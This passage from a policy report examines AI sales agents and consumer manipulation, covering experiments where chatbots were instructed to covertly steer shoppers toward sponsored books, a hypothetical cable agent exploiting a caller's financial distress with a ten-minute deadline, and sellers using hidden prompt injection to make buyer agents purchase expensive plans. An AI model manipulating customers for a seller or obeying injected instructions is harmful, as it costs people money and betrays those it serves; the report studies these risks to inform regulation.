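| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant. People steered by a chatbot wanted their book about as much as people who had used the search page, were about as confident that it suited them, and were about as likely to expect to read it. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

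Supporters of the third view could reasonably cite these figures. If a shopper likes the book, turns down money for it and keeps it after learning about the sponsorship, it is hard to say what she has lost. The catalog also came from lists of readers' favorites, so many of the books a chatbot might have pushed were probably good.

But the test compares the book with a dollar, not with the book she would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a novel she would have picked on her own is worth $5 to her, and the sponsored one is worth $3. She would turn down the dollar to keep either book, so the table doesn't show that the sponsored one leaves her $2 worse off. Her confidence is also weak evidence, because the chatbot had just told her that the other books were less suitable.

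Participants also did not pay for their books. In a real shop, the sponsored product might cost more, as the sponsored flight did in the test of 23 models. Even if customers were happy with their purchases, they could have paid twice as much as necessary, and the publishers of the other books would lose sales.

After the explanation, 26 people who had kept the book with the persuasive chatbot switched to the dollar, about one in six, and 5 switched the other way. On the search page, about one in thirteen of those who had kept the book switched to the dollar. These counts include people who had chosen unsponsored books and so had less reason to switch. Some people may also have reacted to hearing that they had been in an experiment on manipulation, and would not have switched after an ordinary notice about advertising.

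A better test of harm would let participants read equally detailed descriptions of every book on the list and then exchange their book for another. If they exchanged sponsored books much more often than other books, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had led them to choose something they wanted less. The researchers could also ask participants a month later whether they had read the book and liked it.

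Calo objects that people lose control over their own choices. Measuring their satisfaction cannot settle that objection, but the loss of control is a weaker reason to intervene when someone is buying a $7 novel than when they are taking out a loan.

### A shopping assistant without a customer profile

Participants had answered questions about their age, education and reading habits beforehand, but the published instructions to the chatbots contain neither these answers nor any other information about individual shoppers. A chatbot had only what the shopper typed, with no propensity score, purchase history or estimate of when she was likely to give in.

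The chatbot therefore didn't need to predict customers' behavior to have a large effect. It could steer shoppers because it controlled how it described each option and they had few other sources of information. The researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Real customers can do so, which would probably weaken the effect.

The chatbots did adapt to individuals in one respect, by linking sponsored books to tastes the shopper had mentioned. This was among the techniques associated with success. The experiment cannot show how much of the 34 points depended on it, because no version of the chatbot had to praise the sponsored book in the same words to every shopper.

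A large effect without a profile fits the finding that profiles add little to a persuasive conversation, but a profile might still help a seller in other ways. The sponsored books here were chosen at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser could do even better by matching them to each reader's preferences. But more shoppers would then also end up with a book they liked.

### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

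General-purpose chatbots also show people promotions when they are not shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its replies, so someone planning a holiday might find a particular brand in the itinerary. In an experiment with 179 people, they compared this chatbot with a version that labeled its advertising and one that had no advertising.

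People rated answers with unlabeled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. When the advertising was disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Even with a disclosure, 49 percent did not notice any ads, and very few people clicked on the disclosure. Many had noticed the products but did not think of them as advertising.

Given these results, a company might hesitate to label its ads voluntarily, because the label damages trust among the people who see it and does nothing for those who don't. Some participants may have missed the label partly because it sat in a corner of the screen. Several asked the chatbot about the advertising or tried to change their privacy settings by typing to it. A disclosure inside the conversation might reach more of them, although the seller's own chatbot would then be answering their questions.

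*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested where to place an ad in a conversation. The researchers inserted the same short ad into 258 conversations before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People then compared the versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and made 18,576 judgments. From these, the researchers calculated a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so a position that people neither favored nor disliked would get 0.25.

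| Position of the ad | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, with label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

People preferred an unlabeled ad blended into the later part of the answer, but they preferred a labeled ad at the end, separate from the information they had asked for. A labeling rule could therefore help indirectly. If users object to a labeled ad in the middle of an answer, companies have a reason to move it to the end, where readers can skip it. The end position also scored highest when people were asked which ad they would click on, so advertisers might not lose by the change.

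Ai and colleagues did not measure purchases, which can differ from what people say they would click on. They found that companies cannot leave such tests to AI, because the eight leading models they tried as judges agreed with people in only about half of cases. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two versions swapped places. Nearly all the models preferred the ad at the end whether or not it had a label, so they missed the change that disclosure made.

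People dislike the idea of ads in chatbot answers when asked about it in the abstract. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of 48 people in which 65 percent considered such ads unacceptable and 4 percent considered them acceptable. More than a third of the comments about their concerns mentioned trust and objectivity, including the fear of hidden ads. The sample is tiny, but the result contrasts sharply with that of Tang and colleagues, whose participants rated hidden ads most favorably when they encountered them.

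### Telling customers that the seller is an AI

Everyone who used a chatbot in the bookshop experiment knew it was an AI, and most followed its advice when it tried to persuade them. Only 4.5 percent of participants said they never used AI assistants. The notice that the EU AI Act requires on a sales chat would probably change little for customers like these, because they already know they are talking to an AI.

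Disclosing that a caller is a chatbot can greatly reduce telephone sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. An undisclosed chatbot sold as much as proficient human workers, but when it identified itself at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by about 80 percent. Customers cut the conversation short and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less sympathetic, although it used the same script.

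That experiment is the strongest evidence here that disclosure can change what people buy, but it is not clear that disclosure protected them. If the offer was good, customers who hung up because they distrusted machines made a worse decision than those who stayed on the line. The effect was also smaller among people with more experience of AI. Many more people now have that experience, so researchers should repeat the trial before regulators rely on the 80 percent figure.

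Meguellati and colleagues compared ads written by AI with ads by human experts. They found that people were 21 percentage points less likely to choose an AI-written ad when they correctly identified it, though 29 percent of those who guessed correctly still chose it. Knowing the origin may have put people off, but since nobody had told them which ads came from AI, they may instead have attributed an ad to AI because they thought it was bad.

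### Asking for a comparison table

Customers can also defend themselves by asking for information in a form that is harder to slant. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short requests that a user could add to a conversation with an assistant that favored sponsored products. The tests covered ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The most effective request reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and eliminated them in the OpenAI models.

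Asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (the word fragments that models process), might work because a table has to give the same facts about every option. If the bookshop chatbots succeeded largely by neglecting the alternatives, a table would remove much of their advantage. It would also put a price twice as high next to the lower one, making the difference hard to miss.

These tests used models and no human shoppers, so they do not show how many people would think to ask for a table, and people who suspect nothing have no reason to. A shop could also tell its assistant not to make tables, or choose columns that favor the sponsored product. The tactic would be more reliable if the customer's own agent collected the facts and built the table.

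### Disclosures that still need testing

The label in the bookshop disclosed that someone had paid for a book's promotion, but not that the chatbot had instructions to make the other books less attractive. After the researchers' full explanation, people who had seen the labels were about as likely to change their minds as people who had seen none, which suggests that the explanation gave them information the labels had not. A notice could read, "This assistant has been told to sell you this book and may understate the others." It is unknown whether such a sentence would have the same effect during the conversation, without the drama of a debriefing.

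The timing of the warning is another gap in the evidence. Participants in the bookshop study were warned before the conversation, when they could not yet know what the persuasion would look like. A notice after they had chosen a book but before they paid would still let them compare it with others, though it might come too late if they had already become attached to the book. An experiment could show the same notice to one group of customers at the start, to another when a book is recommended, and to a third just before payment.

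Notices about personal data also need trials with real purchases, because participants in the experiments on hidden sensing and tailored advertising were not spending money. The disclosure New York requires for algorithmic prices would be easier to study, because a retailer in a state without that requirement could show it to a random half of its customers and count how many compared prices or left. A useful trial would also measure what customers finally paid, because a notice does not help them if it leads them to a more expensive shop.

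All of these notices depend on a person reading them. A seller could also disclose a sponsorship in a label that a buyer's AI agent can read, so that the agent could ignore the sales pitch or look for cheaper alternatives. The agent would not overlook the label after many purchases, as a tired shopper might. It could still give too much weight to products near the top of a list or to confidently worded descriptions, so a trial of these labels would have to compare the agent's purchases with and without them, using products of known quality and price.

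## What rules for AI sales agents would have to cover

A customer who pays her cable company €25 a month calls with a question about her bill, and an AI sales agent answers. When the agent mentions a larger package, she pauses, and the software classifies the pause as hesitation. She says she will have to see what is left after the rent. The agent combines that remark with two late payments on her account, infers she is short of money, and offers her the larger package for €20 a month if she accepts within ten minutes. After three months the price rises to €35, and the plan renews every month until she cancels.

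If she accepts and forgets to cancel, she pays €375 in the first year instead of €300. The agent can sell her this discounted offer without telling her anything false.

### One call, step by step

| What happens | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An AI answers the phone | The provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI | No general federal duty, but lying about it could be deceptive |
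| It detects hesitation in her voice | The company must tell her about the analysis; high-risk duties start in December 2027 | No specific federal rule |
| It infers money trouble from her words and payments | Data protection law applies, but the emotion recognition rules do not | No general federal rule |
| It chooses the offer because of that inference | The AI Act bans this only if significant harm is likely; the company must disclose a personalized price | The FTC's proposed policy covers hidden personalized prices, but all its examples are increases |
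| The offer expires in ten minutes | Illegal if the deadline is false | Illegal if the deadline is false |
| The plan renews automatically | The company must state the terms, and she has 14 days to withdraw | The FTC's telemarketing rule requires disclosure and consent |

The inference about money is the least regulated part of the call. Her remark about the rent is only words, and her late payments are ordinary billing data. In the EU she can object to profiling for direct marketing, if she finds out about it. Vendors already describe software that combines clues this way. Salesforce's *Reading the Room* gives the example of an agent that classifies a customer as highly frustrated based on a raised pitch, the words "fine, whatever" and a sudden stop in typing.

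The proposed Digital Fairness Act might not stop the company from acting on the inference. Its rule on harmful personalized prices requires reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable, and a remark about rent falls short of that. The company would also point out that it lowered her price, so the case might depend on whether a court looked at the €20 or the €35. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues that vulnerability online depends on a person's situation, including financial pressure and exhaustion. The caller would qualify under that definition, but the proposal would require the caller's circumstances to be grave enough to impair her judgment.

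If the deadline is real, the company has a better defense on the phone than on a website. The proposed general ban on manipulative design applies to online interfaces, and a phone call probably isn't one. The same ten-minute offer might therefore be illegal in a chat window but legal on a call, which is hard to justify when one AI system can handle both. Lawmakers could avoid this by writing the rule to cover automated conversations in any medium.

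The right to withdraw within 14 days should take some of the pressure out of a ten-minute deadline, but it expires long before the price rises after three months. The proposal's main protection against forgotten trials would not help either, because it covers only free trials and the cable company charges twenty euros. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), Christoph Busch welcomes the rule but objects to this limit, since a seller can avoid the rule by charging one euro.

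In the United States, ROSCA applies only to internet sales. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule has similar requirements for a seller that pitches something extra during a customer's call, so the agent would have to explain the renewal and get the customer's consent. It can meet these requirements and still time the offer for when the customer is least able to refuse.

A regulator could challenge the call as a whole. In the EU, it would argue that the company knowingly exploited a misfortune, and in the United States, that a €75 loss repeated across many customers is a substantial injury. Either case would probably depend on why the agent made that offer to that caller, which only the company's records could show.

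### A way out of the conversation

*Vastgelopen in de chatbot* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) opens with a customer who asks for a human and a chatbot that responds by asking what her question is about. The article covers customers who contact energy suppliers, online shops and telecom companies and reach a chatbot first.

The Dutch data protection and consumer authorities want companies to always give customers the option of talking to an employee, to make clear when customers are dealing with a chatbot, and to prevent "incorrect, evasive or misleading" answers, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). These demands rest partly on existing law, since provisions of the Dutch Civil Code require online businesses to provide a direct means of contact, according to bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots*. DutchNews.nl reports that the two authorities also asked the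 European Commission to go further, with rules that would make chatbots fair, recognizable and accessible.

The authorities began writing joint guidelines in the spring of 2026. The consumer authority, ACM, invited comments on transparency, accuracy, human contact, accessibility, data security and autonomous AI systems, and expected to finish in the fall. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) reported on November 30 that the authorities still found the quality of chatbot service often inadequate.

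The most useful word in the Dutch list for sales is "evasive". An agent that keeps answering "cancel" with new offers is evading the request, even if it never says anything incorrect. Access to a human is a limited safeguard, because the human may be a call-center worker who reads out the same software's suggestions and has the same sales target.

### Disclosing whom the agent works for

A rule that an agent must say whom it represents would be easy to follow and hard to oppose. The European Commission (2026) already expects this of AI agents in its guidelines on the AI Act's transparency duties. An agent should identify itself again to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization, and any system covered by the duty must answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. On the phone, a distinctive tone is not enough without a spoken statement. The guidelines also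 suggest that agents could carry digital credentials that let others verify who they are, which would be especially useful when agents deal with each other.

The evidence that such notices protect buyers is mixed. Identifying a caller as a chatbot once cut telephone sales sharply, but labels and a warning had no clear effect in the bookshop experiment. The main objection is that the notices often state what people already know. A customer who phones her cable company knows that its agent works for the company. She would learn more if told that the agent used her payment history to choose the offer.

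Disclosure matters more when the customer could reasonably be mistaken about whose interests the agent serves, such as when the agent is a general-purpose chatbot she also consults about her health and her job.

### Advertising rules at the major chatbots

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers' content. It also said that advertisers would not see users' conversations, and that it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It planned to put ads at the bottom of an answer, where people in *LLMAdBench* preferred labeled ads to appear.

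The following month, by contrast, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising, including product placements in answers. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads, though not in the EU. It said it would exclude topics such as religion, health and political views.

Google's approach is the closest to the cable call. In January 2026 it announced a pilot called Direct Offers for AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Advertisers supply a discount, and Google's system decides when to show it by predicting when a shopper is ready to buy. A discount for someone who has already decided to buy may be harmless or even welcome, but as with any coupon, there is a question of uplift, or whether the discount leads to a purchase that wouldn't have happened without it.

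These policies mostly deal with keeping advertising separate from answers. They cover much less about how advertisers may time their ads, and OpenAI's examples of sensitive topics did not include money trouble. The policies are also voluntary, so a company under pressure to increase revenue can rewrite its own. If it breaks a promise while still advertising it, the FTC could treat that as deception.

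### Limiting what the agent may infer or use

A second kind of rule would forbid the cable company's software from analyzing the caller's voice, or from using signs of financial distress to choose an offer. The AI Act already bans emotion recognition on workers in most cases, and the Digital Fairness Act would restrict advertising based on sensitive data.

The case for limiting voice analysis rests largely on how often the software misreads people. The evidence for limiting the use of profiles is weaker than one might expect. If profiles add as little to a conversation as the political experiments suggest, a ban would do little harm to sellers but also little to protect buyers. The benefit would have to come from protecting the minority whom a profile identifies at a bad moment, and nobody has published an experiment on them.

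The main objection is that the same inference can help the caller. An agent that infers she is short of money could offer her a cheaper plan or tell her about a payment arrangement. If the law required it to ignore her remark about the rent, it would have to respond as if she hadn't said it, which is absurd in a conversation. Deleting the remark might not work either, because the agent could infer the same thing from her late payments.

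Restricting particular uses of the inference that a customer is short of money seems better than restricting the inference itself. The company would be allowed to use evidence of money trouble to reduce what a customer owes in total or to suggest that she wait, but not to set a deadline or sell her a plan that costs more over a year. The €20 offer would break this rule, because the package costs her €75 more in the first year. Basing the rule on total cost would also prevent the company from using the introductory price to defend the offer.

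A data rule can easily miss this. Salesforce, for example, recommends that companies tell customers which signals the software reads and use emotional indicators only in the moment, without building psychological profiles. That would prevent a permanent file on the caller's anxieties, but the cable company doesn't need one, because its pitch works by using her state in the moment. Salesforce separately warns against exploiting emotional vulnerability, which is much closer to what a law would have to prohibit.

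### Limiting what the agent may be optimized for

The bookshop experiment gives the best reason to regulate the objectives of AI sales agents. Changing the chatbots' instructions more than doubled the share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book. No change to the data a company holds has produced an effect nearly as large in these experiments.

The strictest version would be a *duty of loyalty*, which requires an agent to put the interests of the person it serves first. Investment advisers in the United States already owe their clients such a duty. The Digital Fairness Act would create something similar for software that buys things on a consumer's behalf. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, this would be a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification": an agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract,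 or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, would have to disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if she had told the agent to buy without asking.

The rule gives providers a commercial reason to avoid conflicts. Suppose an agent makes 50 purchases a year for someone who never wants to be disturbed. If its provider earns a commission on 30 of them, the agent must interrupt her 30 times for approval, while a competitor that charges a monthly fee instead need not interrupt her at all. But she may get used to approving whatever appears, as people do with cookie banners. The provision also excludes financial services, where a bad loan can do far more damage than a bad retail purchase.

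The cable company's agent is probably outside it as well, since it sells to the caller rather than buying for her. Holding the agent to full loyalty would be difficult. A seller's representative is supposed to sell, and customers do not expect a car dealer to send them to a cheaper one across the road. An agent that had to recommend the best plan on the market would have to recommend competitors, and few companies would pay for such an agent.

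A narrower rule could forbid companies from rewarding an agent for sales alone. Suppose that, per 1,000 callers, a calm script produces 80 sales and 8 early cancellations, while an urgent one produces 90 sales and 25 early cancellations. Training on total sales would favor the urgent script, but training on sales that last would favor the calm one, which keeps 72 customers to the urgent script's 65. In the cable call, the company would have to keep counting cancellations past the third month, when the price rises. Even then, a caller who forgets to cancel would count as a success, so a regulator would also need to check whether customers use what they pay for.

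### Keeping records and a comparison group

If a case depends on why an agent made an offer, companies need to keep evidence of the reason. For the cable agent, this would include its instructions, the model version, the reward used in training, the offers available to it and the call transcript. A regulator could then see whether anyone had told the agent to create urgency and rerun the call without the remark about the rent.

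Some of these rules are already on their way. The AI Act's logging duty will cover the cable company's voice analysis, but usually not a chat agent that analyzes only text. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has published guidance on AI agents. According to a summary by the law firm Cripps, the authority expects businesses to monitor their agents, test their output and fix problems quickly, and it will not accept an agent's autonomy or complexity as an excuse. The guidance has no statutory force of its own.

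Transcripts show what the agent told people, but not what difference it made. For that, the company would have to assign a small random share of callers to a plain agent that makes the same offers without adapting them. Suppose it handles 2 million calls a year and sends 1 percent to the plain agent. That gives 20,000 calls, and if software later identifies a tenth of those callers as short of money, the comparison group for such callers has 2,000 people. The results might look like this:

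| Per 1,000 callers short of money | Plain agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 | 90 |
| Cancellations within six months | 6 | 24 |
| Sales that last | 54 | 66 |

The adaptive agent makes 30 more sales but also has 18 more cancellations, so it gains only 12 lasting sales. With 2,000 people in the smaller group, a difference in cancellations that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison has to include everyone who called, not only those who bought, because the two agents may persuade different kinds of people.

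Privacy is the most serious objection. A complete archive would contain millions of conversations in which people mention debts, illnesses and divorces, and a thief or a curious employee could read them. Companies could limit the damage by deleting most transcripts after a year and keeping a random sample with names removed. Companies will also object that the law would make them collect evidence against themselves. It would, but without such a duty they have a reason not to look for harm.

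### Testing models for manipulation before release

Testing can also start earlier, with the company that develops the underlying model. Developers can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

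The code covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, when aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes extended conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A developer has to evaluate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report its reasoning to the AI Office. A cable company's customers might count as a large population, but the code focuses mainly on democracy and fundamental rights, so an unwanted upgrade would rank low.

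The companies' frameworks differ on whether this kind of testing should cover persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. The April 2025 version dropped the category and left persuasion to OpenAI's rules on model behavior and its usage policies, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

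Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged in 2024 that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it set no threshold because the company thought the capability was too poorly understood. A separate document, Anthropic's constitution, describes how Claude should behave, including toward individual users. The version published in January 2026 lets a business that deploys Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against the people it is talking to. Its examples of forbidden manipulation include false urgency, which would cover an invented deadline in the cable call.

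Written principles are weaker evidence than behavior. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before that version. The model was one of the five in the bookshop experiment, and it did not steer shoppers significantly less than the others. The experiment's unusual instructions may partly explain this, so a good test would use instructions a real shop might write.

The main weakness of testing a model before release is that it doesn't cover what is later added to make a sales agent. In Tannenbaum's trial, an agent trained on commercial conversations outsold a general-purpose one, a difference that no test of the original model would have measured. Someone would also have to test the finished agent, and the seller is in the best position to do it. Reed Smith notes that, according to the EU's AI Act Service Desk, the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may be relevant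 to how companies design agents, so a seller that relied entirely on a developer's safety report would be taking a risk.

### When the buyer sends an agent

Most of these rules assume that the customer on the call is a person. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, which presents a paper by Busch, cites estimates that AI agents could handle 10 to 20 percent of online purchases by 2030. If the cable customer had an AI agent make the call, there would be no pause to analyze and no embarrassment about the rent. The buyer's agent could calculate within seconds that the €20 offer costs €375 over a year, and a ten-minute deadline would give it plenty of time to check other companies.

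Pressure can work on buyer's agents too. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave web-browsing agents tasks on pages that contained dark patterns. The designs steered agents toward the wrong outcome in more than 70 percent of tasks, compared with about 31 percent for people, and more capable models tended to do worse. An agent can be misled without feeling hurried, since it may treat a highlighted button or a confident instruction as information about what to do next.

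Agents also have their own biases. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store and randomly varied products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favored the top row of the page, but they differed in which column they favored. They avoided products marked as sponsored and preferred those endorsed by the store. When another AI made small changes to a product's description to suit the buyers' models, the product's share of sales could increase substantially.

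The aversion to sponsored products is encouraging because it suggests that labels can work better on software than they did on people in the bookshop. But given the preference for endorsements, a shop could easily get around the label by calling a product "our pick" instead of "sponsored". It would then take a case under deception law to establish whether anyone had paid for the pick.

When agents deal with other agents, speed can matter more than quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. The buyers' agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. Developers can probably train away a bias this simple, and newer models may already have less of it, but sellers will look for other biases to exploit.

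Differences between agents could also disadvantage people who can't afford good ones. In Project Deal, an experiment Anthropic described in 2026, employees let AI agents bargain over their belongings. Those with a weaker model got worse deals than those with a stronger one, but did not seem to notice. A poor customer who is hard to pressure might do worse with a free agent than by negotiating herself.

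Her agent also holds information useful to a seller. Suppose she lets it accept any price up to €30 without asking her. If the cable company's agent learns this, it has little reason to offer €25 and no longer needs to infer her willingness to pay from her voice. A duty of loyalty for buyer's agents should therefore include keeping such limits secret, even when a seller's agent asks for them.

Courts have started to decide whether independent agents may shop in online stores. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction in a dispute over Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a US appeals court set it aside in August 2026. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that, under federal computer-fraud law, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. This matters for manipulation because a store that can block independent agents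 can leave customers with only its own assistant. The ruling was preliminary, and Amazon may have other legal grounds for blocking agents.

The law is less clear about what sellers may do to an agent once it arrives. CERRE points out that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. A seller could use hidden text on a page to instruct an agent to buy the most expensive plan, a technique called *prompt injection*. Existing rules also leave it largely unclear whether the consumer, the agent's provider or the seller should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing.

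Lawmakers could treat deceiving an agent as deceiving the person it represents. This rule would clearly cover hidden instructions and false product data. It should not cover every description written to appeal to software, because a shop could then break the law by listing a plan's annual cost in a table that agents read easily. A sensible test might be whether the seller would willingly show the customer the same text. The cable company could pass this test by giving the customer's agent the full first-year price, €375, along with the €20 offer.
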